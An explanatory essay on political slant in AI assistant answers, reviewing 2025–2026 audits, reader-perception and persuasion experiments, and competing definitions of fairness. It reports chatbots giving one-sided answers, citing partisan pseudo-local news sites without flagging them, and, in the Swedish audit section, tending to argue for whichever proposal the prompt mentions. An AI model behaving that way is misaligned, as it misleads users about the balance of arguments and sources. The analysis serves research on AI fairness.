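Audits from 2026 had different results on how often AI assistants give one-sided answers. In one, an OpenAI model gave only one side's arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while in another, an OpenAI model wrote mostly neutral texts. It is even less clear whether readers notice when an answer is one-sided, because researchers have more often tested whether such text changes people's opinions.

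### What fits into thirty words

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six AI models political questions and checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, including ones that backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system. It gave only right-leaning arguments once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7 percent.

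The other models fell in between. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for xAI's Grok 4.3. It was 50 percent even for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles.

This is the best evidence so far that some answers are one-sided. Unlike the models in JANUS, the Post's models had no list of facts to work from. GPT-5.5's answer on taxes also seems to break OpenAI's own guidelines, because OpenAI's recommended answer on that subject gives arguments on both sides.

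However, the Post allowed only 30 words per answer, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The calm, two-sided answer about electric buses has 52 words, so a model with this limit would have to cut almost half of it. It could still keep both sides:

> Electric buses use less energy, cut greenhouse gases and spare people diesel exhaust. But they cost about 80 percent more, use extra energy in winter and need slow electrical upgrades.

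This version mentions all six considerations in exactly 30 words, but it doesn't explain how cold the winter has to be or which points matter most. On the death penalty, where each argument needs some explanation, 30 words may be enough for one good argument or two poor ones. A model that treats a short question as a request for a verdict will use its words to give the verdict and a reason for it. With more space, it might add the opposing case.

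The limit forces models to omit things, but Gemini's results show that they don't have to omit one side. The test measures what a model puts first when it has room for little else. That matters to people who read only the opening lines of an answer, but the 80 percent figure doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT's usual, longer answers are one-sided.

Sorting arguments into left and right causes other problems. Only Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, namely that expansion could strengthen the economy. That made its answer two-sided, but not obviously fairer. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so giving both sides could create false balance. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty. The objection is weaker there, because a majority of Americans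 have supported the death penalty for decades and the dispute is largely about values.

Counting left-leaning and right-leaning arguments also misses omissions that have nothing to do with party politics. A reviewer might label lower emissions a left-leaning argument for electric buses and the higher price a right-leaning argument against them. The wait for electrical upgrades isn't associated with either party, so an answer could leave it out and still count as balanced.

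### Sources that look like local newspapers

An answer can also be one-sided because it relies on one-sided sources. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of seven chatbots. The chatbots were asked election questions involving twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, but only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. ChatGPT cited the sites most often (in 70.8 percent of its answers) and Grok least often (29.2 percent).

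Readers can't easily tell from their names that these sites are partisan. The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator sound like ordinary newspapers, but American Independent Media is behind the Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind the Navigator. In 7.7 percent of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text itself.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. These shares add up to 48.2 percent, so apparently no answer cited both kinds. The gap doesn't necessarily reflect political bias in the models, because the left-leaning networks published much more often during the period.

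NewsGuard's audit can't show how often ordinary election answers rely on such sites, because NewsGuard chose questions that involved them. The audit also counted citations rather than omissions. A chatbot could cite a partisan site for the date of a debate and still give a fair answer, or cite only respected newspapers and ignore one candidate's plans. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

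A test by the US broadcaster NPR shows how a slanted source can shape an answer. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT was using sites of unknown origin that target important House of Representatives races. ChatGPT cited at least one of these sites in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

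NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, where all 16 stories were about McCann. The reason it gave may have been true, since a site devoted to one candidate is likely to publish a lot of detail about him. But the ranking would then partly reflect which candidate had such a site.

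The people behind these sites also seem to understand the value of a neutral tone. They label the Beacon's articles as news and put opinion pieces urging people to vote for McCann on a separate site. They did the same for nine other Democrats. However, assistants can avoid promoting such sites, as Huo reports Google's products did.

### How one-sided texts can average out as neutral

Research from Sweden seems to contradict the Post's results. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), texts from most of the models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics before the September election. But a model's texts can average out to the middle even if many of them are one-sided.

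Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as policy briefs, speeches and social media captions. They used three prompts for each combination, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Six models each answered all 24,717 prompts, producing 148,302 texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five groups: only for the proposal, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it and only against it. It counted refusals separately.

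The researchers scored these groups from 2 (only for) to −2 (only against) and averaged the scores for each issue. If *n*₁ to *n*₅ are the numbers of texts in the five groups, a model's position is

$$b = \frac{2n_1 + n_2 - n_4 - 2n_5}{n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 + n_5}$$

Of Grok's 74 texts on a proposal that Sweden introduce a third legal gender, 11 were only for it, one was mostly for, 25 were neutral, 17 were mostly against and 20 were only against. Although 31 of the texts presented one side alone, the overall position is −34/74, or −0.46, which looks like mild opposition. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that a score near zero can mean either neutral texts or opposing texts that cancel out.

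For the question of whether individual answers are balanced, the groups are more useful than the averages. This table shows on how many of the 107 issues at least half of a model's texts fell into the same group, using only the neutral prompts. The first column gives the Post's results for comparison:

| Company | Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Sweden: issues where most texts gave only the case for | Sweden: issues where most texts were neutral |
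|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 2 | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 38 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 21 | 31 |
| xAI | 40% | 50 | 9 |
| Google | 7% | 27 | 43 |
| Mistral | not tested | 31 | 22 |

OpenAI had the most one-sided model in the Post's test and the most neutral one in the Swedish audit. The two audits used different versions of some models, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. The Post asked for 30-word answers to questions, while the Swedish audit allowed several hundred words. If the task does matter more, a company's model can be called balanced or one-sided only for a particular kind of request.

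Users may often have wanted the Swedish texts to be one-sided. A speech or an opinion piece is supposed to take a side, and few readers would mistake it for an impartial account. Bruinsma and colleagues haven't yet compared the different types of text, so nobody can tell how many of the one-sided texts were analyses or briefings.

The models also tended to write in favour of whatever proposal the prompt mentioned. On average, the five models other than Grok leaned towards both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which point in opposite political directions. No model wrote mostly opposing texts about any of the 107 proposals. The researchers caution that their choice and wording of proposals could partly explain this. Still, a model that argues for whichever idea a user brings up can look neutral between parties while giving each user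 a one-sided text.

For 97 issues, the researchers measured the distance between each model's position and those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The quizzes that supplied the parties' positions allowed only −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be between one and two points away from every party. The actual distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. This is good evidence that the models don't campaign for a party, but it doesn't show that their texts are balanced.

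The "neutral" group includes texts that were roughly balanced, merely descriptive or unclear. A text that explained how an aviation tax works without mentioning any arguments could count as neutral. People haven't finished checking the automatic labels, so the exact counts may change.

Models may be less even-handed when someone asks for voting advice directly. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl describes a Danish study in which all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

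These audits show that assistants give one-sided answers under some conditions, but not how often this happens in everyday use. They also tested models that the companies have since replaced or updated, in conversations where the assistant knew nothing about the user.

### Readers who look for slant can find it

The largest study of how readers see slant in AI answers suggests that they often notice it. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans about the slant of the answers, without naming the models. Participants compared answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

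Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in models from seven of the eight companies. Partisan annoyance alone can't explain the Democrats' view, because they had less reason to object.

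One answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolishing the death penalty because it allows no second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Readers rated the answer as left-leaning despite its calm wording, which is evidence against the suspicion that such wording hides one-sidedness.

But that answer openly recommended abolishing the death penalty, so a reader can tell it took a side without knowing which arguments are missing. The calm, one-sided bus answer is harder to judge because it never recommends buying the buses.

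The study also made slant easier to notice than it is in ordinary use, because the researchers asked people to look for it and gave them another answer to compare. If only one answer mentions deterrence, a reader can see that the other leaves it out.

Comparing readers' ratings with the Post's count of arguments a year later gives a rough check on whether the ratings track real omissions. OpenAI's models did worst in both and Google's did best, but other companies don't fit the pattern. Readers rated DeepSeek's models as neutral on average in 2025, while the Post found only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers. Readers may have missed slant in DeepSeek's answers, or the newer model may be more one-sided. To find out, researchers would have to count the arguments in the same answers that readers rated.

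### What a request for neutrality changes

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that readers saw less slant in answers from a model that had been told to be neutral. The Polarization Research Lab reports that this effect was especially strong among Republicans. Harrison writes that readers also considered these answers better, trusted them more, and were more willing to use the model that wrote them.

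The result could reflect a preference for the tone of the neutral answers, which more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration". A model can add those words without adding any arguments. But the instruction also changed the content. Harrison describes a neutral answer about the death penalty, from a Google model, that acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments from both sides. Readers who preferred it may have been responding to its arguments, its cautious vocabulary or both.

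Some of these words also convey information as well as tone. Readers who see "both sides" learn that there are two positions, even if the answer explains only one. The original bus answers contain no such phrase. A simple test would be to add "this is a complex issue that deserves careful consideration" to the one-sided version, still without the price of the buses, and check whether readers see it as fairer.

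Hall told Harrison that when the facts of an issue are clear, readers might take a neutral, "I'll just tell you facts" tone as a sign of bias. He and his colleagues haven't yet tested this, because they chose questions that depend largely on values.

Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, in which Hall discusses a later round of the study, adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted highest for quality. Partisans rated answers that favoured their own side higher than other people did, but lower than neutral ones. So readers seem to value balance, or at least the appearance of it. But the study doesn't compare their ratings with a list of the arguments each answer should contain, and general impressions may affect these ratings, as they affect ratings of newspapers.

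### Opinions can shift whether or not readers notice the slant

Two experiments show that slanted AI texts can change opinions even when nobody presents them as persuasion. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes one of them. Daniel Karell of Yale University and his colleagues had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two little-known events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for more academic representation for ethnic minorities.

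Some participants read Wikipedia entries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, written from either a neutral prompt or one that asked for a liberal or conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis. Participants then gave their views on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

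The average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia entries and 3.57 after the neutral AI summaries. Karell acknowledges that this difference is small but thinks such effects could accumulate over many uses. The difference also doesn't show which text was fairer, because the Wikipedia entries might themselves leave things out.

Dolan mentions questions about people's opinions but none about whether the summaries seemed biased, so the shift doesn't show that readers missed the slant. A reader might recognise that a summary favours the strikers and still find its points convincing. Reactions to the deliberately slanted texts don't settle this either. The liberal version shifted the opinions of people of all political views, while the conservative version mainly shifted those of conservatives. Liberals may have noticed the conservative slant and discounted it, or just disagreed with it.

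In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested texts closer to the calm, one-sided bus answer. They showed 2,004 Americans a page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from the results with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

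The researchers' sample summary lists the benefits of raw milk under tidy headings and is full of hedges. Raw milk has "potential" benefits, it "may" reduce the risk of asthma, and some of its components "are believed to" strengthen the immune system. The summary doesn't mention any of the harms described in the results GPT-4o used to write it.

On a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favourably than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points less favourably. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also made people less willing to use the product and shifted their policy views, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

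These shifts are striking because everyone could read the four results about harms and the four about benefits on the same page as the summary. But the summary also repeated claims from one side, and repetition makes claims seem truer. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of leaving out the other side, or from people's trust in a summary that seemed to cover the whole page.

Xu and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the summary to give accurate information and how useful they found it. The measures they describe don't include a question about bias, fairness or missing arguments. Trust was about the same for summaries of benefits and summaries of harms (*p* = 0.386), but both kinds were one-sided, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people would have trusted a two-sided summary more.

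Some more direct evidence suggests that AI can influence people without their noticing. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Jakesch and colleagues (2023) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) for the claim that biased AI suggestions can shape users' attitudes, "sometimes without users recognizing it". But someone busy composing a sentence with an assistant that suggests the next words may pay less attention to where its argument came from than someone reading a finished answer.

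### A warning about bias makes ChatGPT less persuasive

If people trust an assistant partly because they think it is neutral, they should become harder to persuade when they learn that it might be biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control increases the amount of affordable housing. Participants discussed that belief with GPT-4.1 in three short rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

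Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen
- a general warning that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party the participant opposed
- the same warning about the opposing party, with facts and a photograph that linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party

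The researchers measured how strongly people held the belief on a scale from 0 to 4. Without a warning, the conversation weakened it by 1.20 points on average. With the warning about training data, the drop was 0.93 points, and with the added material about Altman it was 0.86. That makes the conversation 28 percent less persuasive in the strongest version:

$$\frac{1.20 - 0.86}{1.20} \approx 0.28$$

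The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 40 percent. The share of people who gave up the belief completely also fell, from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, rather than losing interest in the conversation.

The general warning made no measurable difference. It was a routine hedge, like the standing notices that an AI can make mistakes. People reacted only when they learned that the supposed bias went against them.

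This suggests that many people had been giving ChatGPT the benefit of the doubt, since the warning would have had little effect if they had already seen ChatGPT as an opponent. But most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, so perceived neutrality explains at most part of it. The warning also made ChatGPT seem hostile, which may reduce persuasion more than seeming neutral increases it. Participants who saw the blank screen may have had no view about ChatGPT's politics.

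After the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants to rate ChatGPT on a scale from a strong left-wing bias to a strong right-wing bias. The warnings made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to say that it was biased against their party. However, the question was about ChatGPT in general, not about whether the conversation had left out arguments. The two judgements can differ, just as a patient may regard a doctor as politically neutral and still notice that she gave only the reasons for having an operation.

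The researchers also changed people's views of the model's politics without changing the model. They told Democrats that it leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left, using true facts in both cases. Such a warning can therefore make people distrust a balanced answer as easily as a one-sided one. Here it made them keep mistaken beliefs, because ChatGPT's arguments supported the view that most economists share.

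### Tone and one-sidedness have not been tested separately

Experiments have shown that one-sided AI text can change opinions, and that readers often recognise slant when asked to look for it. We can still only infer that readers mistake one-sided answers for balanced ones when no one prompts them, and that calm wording is the reason.

None of these experiments varied tone and one-sidedness independently. Xu and colleagues changed which side the summaries favoured but didn't include a heated version. Karell's group changed framing, tone and emphasis together. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, the instruction to be neutral also changed all three. DiGiuseppe and Robison changed what people believed about the model, not how it wrote. The results therefore can't show whether calm wording hides one-sidedness.

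Readers' lack of knowledge could explain much of the evidence instead. Karell chose obscure events because people have fewer fixed opinions about them, and he thinks a summary of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect. In the search experiment, summaries of benefits influenced people more when they knew less about the subject, although summaries of harms did not show this pattern. But readers can sometimes notice a loss of fairness without a comparison, since they rated Ghafouri and Ferrara's retold debates as less fair without seeing the originals.

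## What makes an answer fair

To judge whether readers are right to call an answer fair, researchers first have to decide what fairness requires. There are four main accounts. An answer might be fair because the assistant would treat the opposite request the same way, because it covers every reasonable viewpoint, because it gives each position the weight the evidence supports, or because people on both sides approve of it. These accounts often lead to the same judgment, but each gives bad results for some kinds of question.

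### Treating mirrored requests alike

Suppose one user asks an assistant to argue for buying electric buses, and another asks it to argue against. The assistant treats the two requests equally if its answers differ only as much as arguing opposite sides requires. It should be equally willing to write both, and equally thorough and cautious in each. AI developers already score their models on pairs of prompts like these.

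This account works best when users want a one-sided text. A campaign speech doesn't have to include the opponent's arguments, but we can check whether the assistant would write an equally good speech for the opponent. We can also use the account to detect uneven refusals. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a model can be biased overall if it refuses political requests from only one side.

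We can also test an assistant by asking the same question while changing what it knows about the user. Fisher and colleagues call a system uniformly neutral if its answers stay about the same. But *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that some models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has revealed a belief.

But two answers can be equally bad. An assistant that left out half of each side's arguments would pass, and so would one that always took the user's side. In the Swedish audit, most models leaned towards whichever proposal the prompt mentioned.

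Fairness is hardest to judge when two requests don't deserve the same treatment. An assistant that argued equally well that the Earth is round and that it is flat would treat both requests alike, but it would mislead the user who received the flat-Earth argument.

### Covering the reasonable viewpoints

In a second account, a fair answer includes every view that a reasonable person might hold. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call such an answer *Overton-pluralistic*, after the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They distinguish two kinds of answer:

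- A *correct* answer is one that people can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept.
- A *reasonable* answer is one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that a significant part of the population would accept.

If a question has no established correct answer, the assistant should present all the reasonable ones.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a measure called the OvertonScore. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 questions about politics, religion, family, work and other subjects. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it (from 1 to 5), and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated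 each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4:

$$\text{viewpoint coverage} = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints covered}}{\text{number of viewpoints found}}$$

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 2/6, or 0.33. One was that stricter laws would reduce violence, which about 61 percent of participants believed, and the other was a mixed position held by about 5 percent. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it raises the score to 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the viewpoints.

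Across all 60 questions, the models averaged 0.39, or 0.48 with weighting. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. Those models are now old, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested three newer ones on the political questions, using a model judge to predict people's ratings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest score of all, at 0.19. In the Washington Post's test, a later Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers. The results may differ partly because the political questions averaged almost ten viewpoints each, so an answer could give two sides and still omit most viewpoints.

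The OvertonScore is most useful for questions that don't divide people into two camps, such as what matters most in a family. It may also reveal missing views in answers that seem neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models' OvertonScores with the ratings of political slant that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had collected, and found that models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (*r* = −0.41). They suggest that a model can seem neutral because it gives one bland, centrist answer and leaves out minority views. That would fit the suspicion that calm answers can be one-sided, but the comparison included only seven models, so a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

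This account has the most trouble with answers padded with bad ideas. An assistant can raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking validity as well. One simple measure of validity is the share of an answer's views that are reasonable. Suppose a question has six reasonable answers. A response that gives only three of them has a coverage of 0.5 and a validity of 1. A response that gives all six plus six baseless ones has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5.

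Even when views are valid, there can be too many to include. The researchers found 17 viewpoints on cutting police funding, and an answer that covered them all fairly would be exhausting to read.

An answer can also cover every viewpoint and still leave out relevant facts. People might think a city should buy electric buses now, buy them later or not buy them at all, and an answer could represent all three views without mentioning the electrical upgrades. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a method that comes closer to detecting such omissions, because it splits people's comments into separate claims and checks how many of those claims an answer covers. But it would still miss a fact that nobody in the crowd had mentioned.

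### Weight in proportion to the evidence

Under Wikipedia's rule of *due weight*, an article should present the significant views published in reliable sources, roughly in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A view doesn't get more space for being popular with the public, so the article on the Earth doesn't treat the idea that it is flat as a serious possibility. The rule uses reliable sources as a stand-in for evidence, which editors usually can't assess for themselves.

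Due weight is most useful on factual questions where the evidence mostly points one way, because it prevents false balance. Newspapers created false balance when they gave similar space to climate scientists and to the few people who denied human influence on the climate. Readers who judged the science by how much space each side got would have thought that experts were evenly divided.

False balance, like a one-sided answer, can result from an omission. An article that quotes a scientist and a denier may report both positions accurately but leave out how much evidence supports each. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window can lead to false balance, and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A calm tone could make this worse, because "experts hold different views" sounds the same whether the experts are split 50 to 50 or 99 to 1.

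Due weight is hardest to apply in disputes about values. Evidence can show how often courts convict innocent people of murder, but not whether a murderer deserves to die. Counting how often each moral view appears in respected books and newspapers would measure the opinions of the people who write them, and there is no obvious reason to give their moral views more space than other people's.

The rule also depends on who decides which sources are reliable. People who distrust universities or newspapers will not accept a balance based on what those institutions publish. Prominence also takes time to build, so a strong new study may at first get less space than it deserves.

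### Approval from both sides

An early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy advised editors to present competing views in a way "more or less acceptable to their adherents". In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed a measurable version of that idea, *maximum equal approval*. Under this standard, an assistant should answer a controversial question in the way that wins as much approval as possible from each side while keeping the two sides' approval equal.

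Stray considered simpler definitions and rejected them. One is that a neutral assistant never changes anyone's mind. Good arguments do change minds, so a model trained to have no effect on people's opinions would hide good arguments or even lie. Accuracy isn't enough either, because a writer can deceive people with true facts alone, as the one-sided bus answer could.

Stray and colleagues later gave the idea a formal definition. Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the approval that answer *y* receives from each side. First, discard any answer if another one would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The remaining answers form a set *P*, which economists call the *Pareto frontier*. Then choose the answer in *P* with the smallest gap between the sides:

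$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

Here are three answers to the bus question with invented scores from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the benefits | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gives benefits and drawbacks | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Says only that it depends on the city | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The vague answer has the smallest gap, but it is eliminated because both sides prefer the answer with benefits and drawbacks. Neither of the other two answers is preferred by both sides, so both stay in *P*. Of these, the answer with benefits and drawbacks has the smaller gap, so it is the best compromise. Without the first step, the rule would favor answers that disappoint both sides equally.

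### What people approved of

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues collected a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, on which Americans disagree mainly about values. For each issue, they collected ten questions, which they either took from Reddit with light editing or wrote based on comments there. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly charged on either side.

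The researchers collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five came from different companies' models that were not told which side to take. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the other three answers, one for each side and one balanced. For the balanced answer, it shortened the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and added an opening and a closing about the trade-offs, without taking a side. The researchers aimed for no more than 150 words per answer and removed bold type and other formatting so that people would react more to the content than the layout.

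The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans. Each participant gave their own position on four issues, read one answer about each, and rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, including "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted these to a scale where 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was just below "agree", not that 68 percent of people approved.

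This table shows average approval from people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue, and how often each kind of answer was the best compromise:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
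| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

The balanced answers did best, although giving the two sides equal paragraphs didn't guarantee equal approval. One side could have distrusted AI more, or thought that GPT-5.4 had chosen weak arguments for its position. Grok's default answers resemble the vague bus answer. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but both liked the balanced answers more. On average, the liberal side approved more of the other four companies' default answers than the other side did, though this varied by issue.

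Approval was less than 10 percent lower on average when people read a balanced answer instead of one that argued for their own side, but it was 26 percent lower among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent lower among liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who objected to seeing the other side at all. That may be true, but one side's paragraph could also have been weaker than the other's, even at equal length, and nobody checked the arguments against an independent list.

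The choice of formula made little difference. The balanced answer was also the best compromise on 60 percent of issues when the researchers measured the gap as a ratio or chose the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side.

### Why approval doesn't show that an answer is complete

People rated whether they approved of each answer and whether it was fair, included their view, summarised the issue well and was biased against them. They also rated whether they trusted the AI and would use it. All these ratings correlated with one another, most of them strongly. The weakest correlations involved the statement about bias, perhaps because it was the only one where agreeing meant criticising the answer. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure a single thing, "ideologically-motivated approval of AI responses", much as ratings of news stories seem to reflect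 one general impression.

People rated answers that took their own side about as fair as balanced answers. On average, agreement that the answer was fair was at most 2 percent lower for the balanced ones. The one-sided answers left out the opposing case, so if people had judged fairness by completeness, they should have rated the balanced answers much higher.

This is some of the best evidence that one-sided answers can pass as fair, though it applies to people who already agree with the answer. Most of the readers had no second answer on the same issue to compare. The evidence doesn't show that a calm tone is the cause, because the researchers didn't test heated versions, and people may find their own side's arguments fair regardless of tone.

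People's comments suggest that tone plays some part. The researchers used a language model to label what people liked about the answers they rated highly. Among comments on one-sided answers, the model labelled 78 percent as praising a respectful, neutral tone and 14 percent as praising a balanced presentation. It also labelled 45 percent of the comments from people who disliked a balanced answer as complaints that the answer was one-sided. The figure for tone seems high for short comments, so the labelling may have been too generous.

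Approval can still reveal a missing case if researchers ask the people whose case is missing. Conservatives gave the liberal answers only 0.47, and liberals gave the conservative ones 0.48. Maximum equal approval depends on such critics from both sides. Stray and colleagues expect people to object both to weak arguments for their own side and to misleading arguments for the other, which should push an assistant towards the strongest honest case for each. But if neither side knows a relevant fact, both can approve of an answer that omits it.

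Stray and colleagues use approval anyway, partly because they think neutrality is meant to keep the trust of people who disagree, so that they can share a source of information. Approval rose and fell with trust and willingness to use the AI. Equal approval also fits the philosopher John Rawls's idea that we should choose rules without knowing which position in society we will occupy. A critic might object that treating a powerful and a powerless group equally preserves the advantage of the powerful one. The researchers answer that their rule gives a small group as much say as a large one, and that people often dispute which side has more power.

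These are good reasons to want an assistant that both sides approve of, but their approval doesn't show that an answer is complete. To judge that, someone who knows the subject has to check what the answer contains.

### Three test questions

Whether murderers should face the death penalty is largely a dispute about values. An assistant should be able to argue both positions equally well, so it is sensible to require equal treatment of mirrored requests. Approval from both sides is also a suitable test, because there is no expert verdict on what murderers deserve. Due weight helps only with the factual parts, such as whether executions deter crime.

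Fairness is less clear when measured by viewpoint coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found nine viewpoints on the subject. The model DeepSeek R1 covered four of them, but only about 7 percent of participants held those four. GPT-4.1 covered three, which together represented 41 percent of participants. To rank the answers, researchers have to choose whether fairness means including more ideas, which favors DeepSeek's answer, or representing more people, which favors GPT-4.1's.

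**Are humans warming the climate?** The evidence has settled this question, so due weight correctly leads to answering yes and explaining why. Equal treatment would require making an equally good case for the wrong answer. Viewpoint coverage works if someone first decides that the question has a correct answer. Otherwise, a mistaken belief could count as reasonable because many people hold it.

Maximum equal approval could fail badly here. Suppose an accurate answer gets an approval of 0.90 from people who accept the science and 0.25 from people who reject it, while an answer that presents the matter as an open debate gets 0.60 and 0.55. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so the rule selects the misleading one because its gap is only 0.05.

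Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading claims, and expect those objections to push assistants towards accuracy. In this example, objections from people who accept the science have already lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.60, but the rule still picks the wrong answer. The scores are invented and real people might react differently, but PARETO can't show whether they would, because the researchers deliberately left out purely factual questions. Some participants complained of false balance even on value disputes. One objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

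The question "Should our city buy electric buses?" mixes facts and values. The buses' cost and winter performance are matters of evidence, but how much a city should pay for cleaner air depends partly on values. No single account of fairness is enough here, but different accounts can apply to different parts of the question. Due weight applies to the factual claims, so a fair answer would present the efficiency advantage as well established, and might add that the 48 percent rise in energy use in cold weather is based on seven buses in one town. Coverage of the reasonable positions applies to the choice itself, so the answer should explain why a city might put health or its budget first.

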